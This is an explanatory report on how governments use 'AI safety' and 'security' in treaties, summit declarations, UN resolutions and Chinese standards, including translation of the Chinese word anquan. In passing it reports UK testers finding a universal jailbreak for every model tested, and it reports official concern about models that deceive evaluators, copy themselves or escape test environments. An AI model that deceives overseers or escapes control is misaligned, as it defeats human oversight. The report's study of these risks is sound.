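# Safety and national-security language in international AI agreements

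## What do "safety" and "national security" mean when governments talk about AI?

Governments describe the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) in terms of both safety and national security. Officials who speak of "AI safety" usually mean that a powerful system may malfunction or escape human control, and that countries should work together to prevent this because the damage would cross borders. Officials who speak of "national security" are concerned with rival states. They see AI as adding to a state's military and economic strength, so they want to guard their own systems and keep the best technology away from opponents.

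The same people use both terms. In September 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the House of Commons that AI "poses risks to our national security", according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* shows that by 1 December he had promised to put "AI safety" at the top of the agenda of the G20, the group of large economies that Britain chairs in 2027. He may well have meant much the same dangers both times, but the choice of word matters because it affects which ministry handles the problem, what it does, and whether it treats a country like China as a partner.

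### Harm with and without an attacker

Engineers distinguish safety from security by whether anyone intends the harm. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) illustrate the difference in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line, which may garble a few characters. Alice runs her message *m* through a public formula to produce a short number, the checksum CRC(*m*), and sends both. Bob runs the same formula on the message he receives. If his number differs from hers, he knows that the line damaged the message. The noise is not deliberate, so it will almost never alter the message and checksum so that they still match.

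If an opponent, Eve, is on the line, she can rewrite the message, compute the correct checksum for her version and send both on, and Bob's check will pass. To guard against Eve, Alice needs cryptography. She can send a message authentication code, MAC(*m*, *k*), computed with a secret key *k* that only she and Bob hold. Eve can still change the message, but without the key she cannot compute the matching code.

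The checksum is a safety measure, and the code is a security measure. Lin and colleagues apply the same distinction to AI, where a safe system avoids unintended harm, even in conditions its makers did not foresee, while a secure one withstands deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A self-driving car is unsafe if it misreads the road in a sudden downpour, and insecure if a hacker can disable its brakes remotely.

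Accidents and deliberate attacks call for different ways of thinking. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that accidents follow statistical patterns. With enough data, an engineer can estimate how often a fault will occur. That estimate fails when an attacker can deliberately trigger, on every run, a fault that would occur by chance once in a million. Security specialists therefore plan for the worst case. Diplomats know this distinction from nuclear energy, where governments negotiated separately over accidents and malicious acts, and the rules for sharing information diverged as a result.

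Safety and security overlap in practice. A hacker who hijacks a car and crashes it turns a security failure into a safety failure. A chatbot that relies too readily on what users tell it has a safety flaw that an attacker will eventually exploit. Lin and colleagues place misuse, where someone uses an AI system to harm others, at the intersection of the two fields. Governments have treated misuse as a safety issue in some years and a security issue in others.

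### What officials mean by the words

Britain published definitions of AI safety and AI security in November 2023, when it founded the first state body for testing advanced AI. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) defines safety as preventing harms from AI that "could be deliberate or accidental", and security as protecting AI systems from people who want to disrupt, damage or steal them. On these definitions, a terrorist who asks a chatbot for help with a virus poses a safety problem rather than a security problem, unless he attacks the chatbot itself. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the words in nearly the same way. It counts both malicious misuse and malfunction as safety problems, and uses security to mean resistance to technical interference. More than 30 countries and international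 organisations, including China, nominated advisers to this scientific survey. Some philosophers define safety more broadly. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that it includes any work that aims to reduce harm from AI, whether the harm is catastrophic or everyday.

In February 2025 the British government began describing the misuse of AI as a security issue instead of a safety issue. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as "serious AI risks with security implications". All of these would have counted as safety risks under his department's definition from fifteen months earlier.

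The institute's new name does not describe its work well. In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the Center for AI Policy feared that the institute would study only harms with a clear perpetrator and neglect systems that fail on their own, but that fear now looks exaggerated. In November 2026 the institute warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*), and loss of control is a safety risk in the strictest sense. In May 2026 it had also agreed to share research and testing practices with the Australian AI Safety Institute (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*).

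Most governments use "AI safety" to mean, roughly, preventing harm from AI systems, above all unintended harm such as malfunction or loss of human control. Many also include misuse. Qi and colleagues describe a problem that arises when the term is left undefined. Academics call for "AI safety" rules and assume the term includes protection against attackers, but policymakers who are used to the narrow meaning write rules only about accidents. The discussion then unintentionally leaves out attackers.

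### Three senses of "security"

Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reports that experts agree AI security means protecting models from outside threats and disagree only about what "safety" means. That may be true of specialists, but ministers use "security" much more loosely, for at least three aims.

One aim is to protect the AI system itself, which is AI security in the strict sense. This means protecting the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that define the model), data and safeguards from attackers such as criminals, disloyal employees or foreign intelligence services.

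Another aim is to protect people from misuse of AI, as when a system does what a fraudster or terrorist asks. Such misuse doesn't require breaking into anything.

National security is the protection of a state against threats to its survival, territory or power. Governments often count their technological lead as part of it. The Center for AI Policy observed in 2025 that American policymakers wanted superior AI capabilities and worried about China "catching up". That worry is about relative strength, and it would apply even if no Chinese model ever harmed anyone.

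British ministers combined these meanings when they explained the institute's new name. In his written statement, Kyle justified the change on grounds of both national security and protecting citizens from crime. The government's statement to the Commons, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, adds that risks may also come "from the models themselves", which is a safety concern presented as a security one. The problem hardly arises in this form in Chinese, because one word, *anquan* (安全), means both "safety" and "security".

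The difference between the aims matters most when two rivals negotiate. The United States loses nothing, and probably gains, if China protects its model weights better against criminals or stops a fraudster. But one side can extend a technological lead only if the other falls further behind. Two governments can therefore both keep a promise of "security" in the first two senses, but they cannot both have the lead.

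### One example: a model that can help make a biological weapon

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* covers a December 2025 report by the UK's AISI, which found that non-experts were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus when they used AI models than when they used the internet alone. Bengio and colleagues record that several companies added safeguards to their models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April 2026 warning from an international group of experts that AI was lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. It is uncertain how far any of this translates into actual weapons. Studies of the whole process are rare, expensive and legally difficult, and Bengio and colleagues report a continuing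 debate over whether AI mainly enables novices or mainly speeds up people who are already trained.

Suppose first that there is no attacker. A vaccine researcher asks an AI model for help, and it suggests a dangerous modification that neither she nor the developer foresaw. The remedy is for evaluators to test the model and for the developer to fix the problems they find. This work suits a science ministry, and Britain's AI Safety Institute began in one. A rival state looks like a natural partner, because an outbreak that began in its laboratories would spread to other countries.

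Suppose instead that someone steals the model's weights or tricks the model into ignoring its safeguards. Transformer reports that the British testers found a "universal jailbreak", a general technique for getting past safeguards, for every system they tested. In either case, the remedy is to harden the system, so the government turns to its cybersecurity agency. The rival country becomes a suspect because its intelligence service may be the thief, though it too has reason to keep such weights away from criminals.

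Stopping a terrorist who simply uses the model requires different measures. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, recommend several layers of defence, which Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* lists as access restriction, precursor screening, misuse detection, and deterrence and response. Google DeepMind, for instance, lets only selected researchers use AlphaProteo, its tool for designing proteins. Companies that make DNA to order can check requests for dangerous sequences. Access limits leave gaps, however. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. Police, health and interior ministries therefore also prepare in case prevention fails. Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in autumn 2026 with £100 million of public money. Its first tasks are early detection and faster vaccines, according to the founding text reprinted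 in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Rivals can cooperate here because both fear the terrorist, but they will still hesitate to exchange details, since a precise account of what the model can do comes close to instructions for an attack.

The dangerous user may also be a rival government that has a weapons programme or merely wants to take the lead. Officials who see the model this way turn to export controls on chips, software or the model itself, and the trade and defence ministries take charge. Officials also become wary of helping the rival test its models, because making a model more reliable also makes it more useful.

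These remedies are not interchangeable. A chip ban will not stop a terrorist who subscribes to an AI service, and it may be a weak tool against biological risk. The Hindustan Times explains that a relatively lightweight model trained on the right genetic data can design viruses or toxins without the large amount of computing power that general-purpose AI needs. Screening DNA orders does not help any country keep a technological lead.

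The division between ministries also changes. The British reorganisation of July 2026, set out in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*, moved the AI Security Institute into the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. It also moved the Investment Security Unit, which screens foreign takeovers for national-security risks, out to the ministry for business and trade. In Washington, the Commerce Department both licenses chip exports and houses the American body that tests AI models.

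Labels also affect who receives the results. In 2023 the British government promised to make the institute's work "available to the world". In 2025, under the new name, ministers said they would share the research "with our allies". That phrase alone is weak evidence of a change, and by December 2026 Burnham was again offering the institute's expertise to "other countries", not just allies. But even allies can be denied access to models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until an American review was complete. If those reports are right, the American review delayed British safety tests. Britain's AI minister said in October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models.

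### How a problem becomes a matter of security

Political scientists call this step *securitization*. Ole Wæver coined the term in the 1990s and developed the idea with Barry Buzan and other colleagues in what became the Copenhagen School of security studies. A speaker with authority, such as a president or a minister, claims that something threatens the survival of a thing people value, usually the state. An audience of legislators, voters, officials or allied governments has to accept the claim. If they do, the speaker can take an exceptional measure that they would have refused in ordinary politics.

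Chip controls fit the pattern fairly well. A president declares that a rival's progress in AI endangers the nation, legislators and allies agree, and the government forbids companies to sell a commercial product to willing customers. This doesn't imply that the threat is invented, because the theory describes how claims win acceptance, whether or not they are true.

A grave warning alone is not enough to securitize an issue. When Burnham told a parliamentary committee in November 2026 that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, he spoke with authority, named a threat and had an audience. But he described a danger to humanity at large and asked for an international agreement, which is an ordinary diplomatic measure. Another group of scholars, the Paris School, adds that securitization can also happen without dramatic speech, through routine paperwork and surveillance. An example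 would be a licensing office that treats every shipment of chips as a possible threat.

Many theorists distrust the process because it shields leaders from scrutiny and encourages overreaction. Others point out that it brings attention and money to neglected dangers, an argument also common in climate policy. Scholars have since extended this debate to AI.

### Declarations, treaties and export controls

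Governments that want to act on either vocabulary have three main instruments.

A declaration is a joint political text that creates no legal duties for the states that sign it. Governments can agree on one in weeks. It can give a danger a common name and lead to further work. The 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park produced the Bletchley Declaration, and world leaders there also mandated the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments can also easily refuse to sign, as the United States and Britain did with the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025. Burnham's proposed "Manchester Compact" on AI safety would probably be a declaration, since the G20 works through leaders' statements.

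A treaty binds the states that ratify it. It can set precise limits, require governments to report accidents and provide for inspectors to check on them. But it takes years and needs domestic approval, and states often insist on a clause that excludes defence and national security. In September 2026, Darren Jones, a former British minister, called for a treaty on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

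A government can impose export controls without any other country's agreement. It lists certain goods, software or technology, forbids companies to send them abroad without a licence, and punishes those that do. The controls can take effect at once and can slow a rival down, but they don't commit the rival to anything. The United States can't use them to make Chinese laboratories test their models or report accidents, because that requires China's consent.

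## What happens to the distinction in translation?

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". A translator who finds it in a speech by China's president, Xi Jinping, has to choose between the two English words, and readers abroad may mistake that choice for a statement of policy.

Chinese speakers can usually tell from the neighbouring words whether *anquan* (安全) means safety or security. It is part of the word for a safety belt (安全带) and of the full name of the UN Security Council (安全理事会). After "food" it means safety, and after "state" it means national security. "AI *anquan*" (人工智能安全) is harder to interpret because AI can cause harm, be attacked or add to a state's power, so the reader has to look at the rest of the document.

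In July 2024 the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, which the official English version translates as "safety". The clause appears in a section on national security, but the items around it include disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosafety, and the leaders dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024), a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, infers from this that the leaders had in mind large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics. He thinks the word meant something different in an older party slogan, that AI must be *anquan*, reliable and controllable, where the context pointed to national security and China's sovereign control over the technology.

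Where the context doesn't show which meaning is intended, Sheehan writes "safety/security". *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that resemble the British and American institutes, does the same for the titles it cites. It also gives 人工智能安全研究所 as a translation of "AI Safety Institute". The same characters could equally translate "AI Security Institute", so the British institute's 2025 name change from "Safety" to "Security" is almost undetectable in Chinese.

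### The same texts in Chinese and English

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's main statement of principles on the subject, in October 2023. *全球人工智能治理倡议* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2023) gives the text in both languages. *Anquan* occurs six times in the Chinese, and each time the English has "security" or "secure". The word "safety" never appears. In the call for countries to improve AI's 安全性, 可靠性, 可控性 and 公平性, the English has "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". The translators also turned 社会安全 into "social security", which suggests pensions to an English reader, though the drafters presumably meant a safe and orderly society.

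Earlier Chinese statements in English had used "safety". Huang noticed the change at the time in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* and thought it might signal a turn towards more practical concerns.

Later documents count against that reading. In July 2024, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) listed nearly the same four qualities, this time as "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness". Two months later, TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), which it drew up to implement the 2023 Initiative. The framework's official English title also uses "safety". If "security" had marked a new policy, the committee carrying out that policy would probably not have gone back to "safety" within a year.

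Another possible explanation is that the translators of the AI Initiative simply kept the word "security" from earlier diplomatic texts. The AI Initiative calls for "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy that belongs to Xi's Global Security Initiative, a programme for international order in general. The bilingual concept paper for that programme, *全球安全倡议概念文件* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, translates *anquan* as "security", as expected in a text about wars and regional conflicts.

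Even an accidental choice of wording can spread, however. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same English wording on its website in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). China's ambassador to the UN then sent the text to the Secretary-General, and the cover of the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Zhang, 2023) gives English as the original language. The UN library holds the letter in all six official languages. A translator working from the English into French or Spanish starts from "secure" and cannot see that the Chinese left the question open.

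The governance framework has used "safety" in English in every edition. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European office that follows Chinese standards, notes that the 2025 version came out in Chinese and English together. Version 3.0 followed in 2026. Foreign commentators are less consistent. DataGuidance (2024), a legal news service, called the first edition a "Security Governance Framework" but described its contents as "AI safety risks" in the same article. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, announced in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, was also presented to English readers in terms of safety. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese political language, summarized it as a promise of "safe development".

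The word "security" appeared again in English after Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, says Xi urged both countries to 防范人工智能安全风险, literally "guard against AI *anquan* risks", and to keep AI under human control. Xinhua's English version, quoted by Rediff (2026), has "security risks associated with AI", which readers could easily take as a remark about hackers or foreign rivals. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) uses "safety", which is probably closer to Xi's meaning, since the words about human control follow directly.

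In Xinhua's Chinese report, Xi speaks of 人工智能, the ordinary term for AI, while Trump speaks of 超级智能 ("super intelligence") because the reporters literally translated the American administration's own name for AI. A Chinese reader who doesn't know the administration uses that name might think the two presidents were discussing different technologies.

| Chinese text | Phrase with *anquan* | English version |
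|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | 安全性 | "secure" |
| Party leadership's decision, July 2024 | 人工智能安全 | "safety of artificial intelligence" |
| TC260's framework, 2024 to 2026 | 人工智能安全治理框架 | "AI Safety Governance Framework" |
| Pledge by Chinese AI companies, December 2024 | 人工智能安全承诺 | "AI safety and security" |
| National standard for generative AI, April 2025 | 安全基本要求 | "Basic security requirements" |
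| Xinhua on the Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | 人工智能安全风险 | "security risks associated with AI" |

The right-hand column shows no trend. It is safest to assume that the word "safety" or "security" in the English version of a Chinese government text is, by itself, weak evidence of what the drafters meant.

### What the word covers in China's domestic rules

China's national standard for generative AI, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), lists the risks that count as *anquan*. Regulators issued it in April 2025, and it took effect that November. It applies mainly to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports the filing and testing of those services.

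An appendix names 31 risks in five groups. The first group has eight entries on content that violates "socialist core values", including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, undermining national unity and promoting terrorism. The second has nine entries on discrimination. The third has five on commercial violations, such as leaking trade secrets, and the fourth has seven on individual rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last group has two entries on inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields like medicine and finance.

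The testing rules give the most weight to political and discriminatory risks. A company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month, with at least 50 questions on each political or discriminatory risk but only 20 on each of the others. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The company must also compile at least 500 questions that the model has to refuse and another 500 that it should not refuse. The second set has to cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making the model refuse every question on a sensitive topic.

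The standard also covers ordinary AI security. Developers have to look for backdoors, watch for attacks through user input and keep the training environment separate from the one that serves customers. But none of the 31 entries mentions loss of human control or help with biological weapons. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, technical guidance from February 2024 had encouraged companies to consider "long-term risks" such as deception and self-improvement, and the first draft of the national standard left that language out.

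The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explain in a note that the Chinese drafters had supplied an English title with "security". The translators preferred "safety" for most of the text because they judged that the drafters were mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse. "Safety" fits wrong medical advice, but it fits the first eight entries less well. A chatbot that defends Taiwanese independence may be running exactly as its developer intended, with no attacker involved, so by the engineer's definitions it has neither a safety problem nor a security problem. The authorities want to protect political order, and *anquan* can be extended to cover that more easily than either English word.

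### Does Beijing fear the same dangers as the West?

Carnegie researchers see growing concern about extreme risks behind the ambiguous word. In 2024 Sheehan traced this concern from prominent computer scientists, some of whom had warned of catastrophe since about 2020, into party documents. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found much more explicit language in the second edition of the framework, which warns that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and proposes "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for systems that escape human direction.

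Version 3.0 goes further. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express in September 2026 that it covers models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. It also recommends that developers check safety during training. All three versions are guidance, though, and China's binding rules are in other documents.

The China Media Project warned in 2025 against assuming that people who use the same words have the same concerns. Singer had cited the pledge of December 2024, in which 17 Chinese companies promised to test their models for "AI safety and security", as evidence that Chinese and foreign developers agree on safeguards against catastrophe. The project's researcher Alex Colville replied that 10 of those companies had contributed to the standard with the 31 risks, so they probably understood the phrase as the state does, with political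 control first. He also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two gave a stock answer about the government's good work. The third named some programmes but added official ones and praise for national unity.

A handful of questions to three chatbots proves little about the whole industry. The standard is much better evidence, because a company must satisfy the Cyberspace Administration before it can legally launch a model in China, regardless of what it has pledged abroad. However, the translators in Washington doubt whether officials can enforce the standard's strictest provisions in such a competitive industry.

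Sheehan and Singer disagree with Colville less than it appears. They describe what Chinese experts and officials worry about, while Colville describes what companies must do, so both accounts can be right. Sheehan and Singer themselves write that control of political content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and they do not expect this to change. The framework's references to loss of control count for more because Beijing does not seem to have written it mainly to impress foreigners. The authorities released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before the UN General Assembly, and Chinese standards bodies had already turned parts of the first edition into technical rules. Since then the Cyberspace Administration, which is also China's chief internet censor, has itself called for vigilance about advanced models that bypass the controlled environments meant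 to contain them.

Sheehan and Singer connect the two readings by pointing out that an AI system that escapes human control also escapes the party's control. A Chinese official can therefore take the danger seriously for reasons that a Western safety researcher would only partly share.

### French, Russian, Spanish and German

English is unusual in having separate words for safety and security. Chinese has one word for both, as do Russian (*bezopasnost*), Spanish (*seguridad*) and German (*Sicherheit*). The Russian, Spanish and German words each appear both in the term for a safety belt and in the name of the Security Council. Russian factory safety rules use *bezopasnost*, which is also the "B" in FSB, the Russian security service. When German newspapers called the 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park the *KI-Sicherheitsgipfel*, readers couldn't tell from the name whether the meeting would cover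 faulty software or espionage. German engineers often avoid this ambiguity by using the English words.

French has two words, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, but they do not correspond neatly to the English pair. At a French airport, *sécurité* is protection against crashes and *sûreté* is protection against hijackers. Nuclear engineers do the reverse and use *sûreté* for the prevention of accidents. In AI, governments mostly use *sécurité* for both safety and security. The Canadian AI Safety Institute is the *Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle*. France's institute, INESIA, also has *sécurité* in its name, but English texts usually translate it as "security". That translation may be reasonable, since the French secretariat for defence and national security helps to run the institute, but a translator could not infer it from the French word alone.

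The reverse problem arises when an English text uses both words side by side. The UN General Assembly's resolution of March 2024 concerns "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems. In the Chinese title, the three adjectives are 安全 (*anquan*), 可靠 and 值得信赖. The translators had already used *anquan* for "safe", so they translated "secure" as 可靠, which means "reliable".

### How nuclear diplomats handled the problem

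The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear body, has needed both concepts for decades and publishes a glossary that distinguishes them. The agency defines nuclear safety as running a plant properly and preventing accidents, so that radiation does not harm people or the environment. It defines nuclear security as preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other malicious acts. The glossary's 2007 edition acknowledges that there is no exact distinction between the general words "safety" and "security", but draws one for its own purposes.

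The agency's translators then had to find a pair of terms in every official language. Where a language had only one word, they qualified it or took a second word from elsewhere. German is not an official language of the agency, but Germany does much the same in its own nuclear policy.

| Language | Nuclear safety | Nuclear security |
|---|---|---|
| French | *sûreté nucléaire* | *sécurité nucléaire* |
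| Spanish | *seguridad nuclear* | *seguridad física nuclear* ("physical") |
| Russian | *yadernaya bezopasnost* | *fizicheskaya yadernaya bezopasnost* ("physical") |
| Chinese | 核安全 (*he anquan*) | 核安保 (*he anbao*, "guarding") |
| German | *nukleare Sicherheit* | *nukleare Sicherung* ("securing") |

The convention holds best among specialists. Chinese leaders kept using *anquan* in public for both ideas, and they called the Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016 核安全峰会, where the agency's translators would have written 核安保. Even so, an inspector and a plant manager from different countries can look up what each term commits them to. China has shown that it finds such lists useful by leading the work on a glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers published together in 2015.

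Negotiators on AI could easily borrow the method, reserving 人工智能安保 for protection against attackers and 人工智能安全 for accidents and loss of control. They would still have to decide where misuse belongs, and British ministers have already moved it once. Political content would be harder to place. Nuclear diplomats agreed from the start that the harm was radiation, so they only had to sort its causes, but governments have no such agreement about AI. As long as China's standard counts a chatbot's answer about Taiwan as an *anquan* risk, an AI glossary would need either a separate entry for political control or a sentence excluding it.

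## How have summit declarations and UN resolutions used the two words?

Governments have written their joint texts on AI mostly in English and without an agreed glossary. Between 2023 and 2026, the favoured term changed from "safety" to a phrase combining safety and security, then to "security" alone. None of these texts, including the UN General Assembly resolutions, is legally binding, so diplomats could change the wording from one meeting to the next without amending any law.

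### Bletchley and Seoul

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. The official text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), uses "safety" for nearly every serious danger, while the word "security" occurs only once, in "food security". The signatories saw "particular safety risks" in the most capable general-purpose models. They expected harm from deliberate misuse and from models that don't do what humans intend, and they worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology. "Safety" therefore included attackers, as it did in the definition Britain published when it founded its institute that month.

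The signatories promised fairly little, so the United States and China could both sign without changing their domestic policies. They agreed to identify shared risks, build their own policies in response, support a network of scientific research and meet again in 2024. They placed the strongest responsibility for testing on the companies that develop the models and accepted that countries' approaches might differ.

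On the summit's second day, a smaller group discussed how governments might test new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies as participants, but not China. When Britain announced the plan, it said the tests would cover risks to national security as well as safety and harm to society. The phrase "national security" doesn't appear in the declaration that China had signed. Officials may have been willing to talk with allies, but not with a rival, about how a model could help someone build a weapon. Two texts from the same week can't prove that, but the pattern continued.

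The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The next day, 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement by ministers. China signed neither. Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, also did not sign the ministers' statement, but Mexico and New Zealand did. The leaders named "safety, innovation and inclusivity" as their goals and promised to link their AI safety institutes. They also promised to protect "democratic values", a commitment that China would have found hard to accept.

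The ministers were much more specific about the dangers. In the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they described models that could help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They put both risks under the heading "Safety", though they also wrote "safety and security" four times without explaining what "security" added.

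The ministers cited Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. Rival governments can agree on that goal more easily than on AI in their own weapons programmes.

The ministers at Seoul also made the most concrete promise in any of the summit texts. They wanted to define thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer took precautions, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

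### Where "safe, secure and trustworthy" came from

The leaders in Seoul used the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" twice. It had started as an American slogan less than a year earlier. In July 2023 the Biden White House persuaded seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to accept voluntary commitments, which it grouped under the headings of safety, security and trust.

At that point, the companies made separate commitments on safety, security and trust. For safety, they promised to test models before release, including for whether they could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and to share what they learned about risks. For security, they promised to protect the systems themselves by guarding unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal employees and letting outsiders report weaknesses. To earn trust, they promised to mark AI-generated content,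 publish what their models could and couldn't do, and study bias and threats to privacy. An engineer would have recognised this distinction between safety and security, except that misuse was placed under safety.

The difference had already faded by October. President Biden's executive order on AI had all three adjectives in its title, but its first principle combined two of them in a single requirement, that AI must be "safe and secure". The explanation of that principle covered testing, biotechnology, critical infrastructure and other dangers to national security. On the same day, the G7 published a code of conduct for AI developers under its Hiroshima Process. The G7 governments said they wanted to promote "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" worldwide. In the code, they ask companies to test for risks, protect model weights and label AI content, but they don't specify which adjective each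 task falls under.

President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. By then the formula no longer depended on American policy, because the United States had taken it to the UN.

### The two UN resolutions

The General Assembly adopted the American text on 21 March 2024. According to the United Nations, it did so without a vote, which means no country objected strongly enough to demand one. The first draft had 55 sponsors, and China wasn't among them. *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, from the UN's economic and social department, reports that more than 120 other member states eventually backed the text.

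The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) contains a definition of the formula, but it defines the three adjectives together. Safe, secure and trustworthy systems are those that are:

- human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical and inclusive;
- respectful of human rights and international law;
- privacy-preserving, oriented towards sustainable development, and responsible.

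Of the qualities listed, "reliable" is probably the closest to what an engineer means by "safe". None requires a system to withstand an attack, which is what "secure" would normally mean. Most belong under "trustworthy", if anywhere. The American diplomats brought a phrase with three fairly distinct parts to New York, and it became a general term for good AI.

Elsewhere, the resolution lists accidents and attackers at the end of a long list of risks, after digital divides, discrimination and threats to privacy. The Assembly encourages states to have systems tested before deployment, to let users report weaknesses and misuse, and to invest in physical security and the security of AI systems. Its strongest request is that states stop using AI systems that cannot be operated in line with human rights law.

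Defining the words so loosely had an obvious diplomatic advantage. A government that cared about development could support the resolution for its promises on the digital divide, and one that cared about loss of control could point to its language on testing. But it would be hard to identify a country that violates the "standard of safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, since the text does not specify what the standard requires.

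China brought its own resolution to the UN General Assembly less than four months later. *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) is mainly about helping developing countries with infrastructure, training and access to technology. The Chinese drafters kept the American formula and most of its definition, but left out "privacy preserving", "sustainable development oriented" and "responsible". The omission of privacy stands out given how the Chinese state treats it, though the drafters may simply have wanted a shorter list. They were still interested in development, since the text refers elsewhere to an information society that is "development-oriented".

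The Chinese resolution also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. The United States could support this wording because its own resolution in March had used almost the same words, though the phrase could be read as a complaint about American trade restrictions. When the Assembly adopted the text on 1 July 2024, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked a proposed US Treasury rule limiting American investment in Chinese AI, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. He also thanked the United States for its "positive role" in the negotiations. Both resolutions refer to transferring technology "on mutually agreed terms", so governments can decline to transfer it.

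Both resolutions are limited to non-military AI. The American definition covers only systems "in the non-military domain". The Chinese text adds that it "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. Neither country wanted the General Assembly to discuss its weapons as part of sustainable development.

The two resolutions exclude military AI, but not national security as such. Chip licences and investment bans are civilian measures even when the government imposing them is worried about a foreign army, and neither resolution rules out discussing them. Some binding treaties explicitly exclude national security, and those exclusions have legal consequences that a resolution can't have.

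### Why Britain and the United States refused at Paris

France and India chaired the next summit, in Paris, in February 2025. Its final text, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), covers only civil uses of AI. It names problems including unequal access to AI, market concentration, energy use and false information. The participants welcomed a platform for public-interest AI and new bodies to study AI's effects on energy and jobs.

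The statement uses "safe, secure and trustworthy" twice, both times in a longer list with words such as "ethical" and "human-centric". It also praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on AI safety. But it doesn't mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control, or include the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul.

Business Standard (2025) reported that 58 countries signed, along with the European Union and the African Union. The exact number is slightly uncertain because one published list has 58 entries for states but includes Estonia twice. The list also includes UN bodies, research institutes and the company Hugging Face. China and India are on the list, but it omits six countries that had agreed on the Bletchley Declaration: Britain, the United States, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

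The American delegation gave no detailed reason for refusing. The best evidence of its reasons is Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the summit. He said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Though dismissive of safety in the Bletchley sense, he took national security seriously, promising to guard American AI and chips against theft and to stop adversaries from acquiring dangerous capabilities.

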